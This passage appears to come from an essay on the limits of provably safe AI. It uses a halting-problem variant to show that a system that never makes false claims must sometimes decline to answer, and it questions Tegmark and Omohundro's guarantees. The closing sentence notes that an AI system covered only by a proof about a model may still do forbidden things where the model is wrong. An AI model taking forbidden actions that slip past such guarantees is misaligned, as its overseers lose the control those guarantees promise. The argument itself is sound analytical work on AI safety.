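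A variant of Turing's halting argument shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a program queries the AI system about whether the program will ever stop. The program stops if the answer is "no" and otherwise runs forever. A system that never makes a false claim can't answer "yes" or "no", so it has to decline to answer, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out and give the correct answer, "no", which the system cannot give.

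This matters little for a gatekeeper that can refuse to approve a plan, but more for anyone who promises a system that can do everything people can do and never makes a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that AI cannot do what is provably impossible also depends on the strict meaning of "guarantee". If the proof covers only a model, the AI system may still do the forbidden thing wherever the model is wrong.
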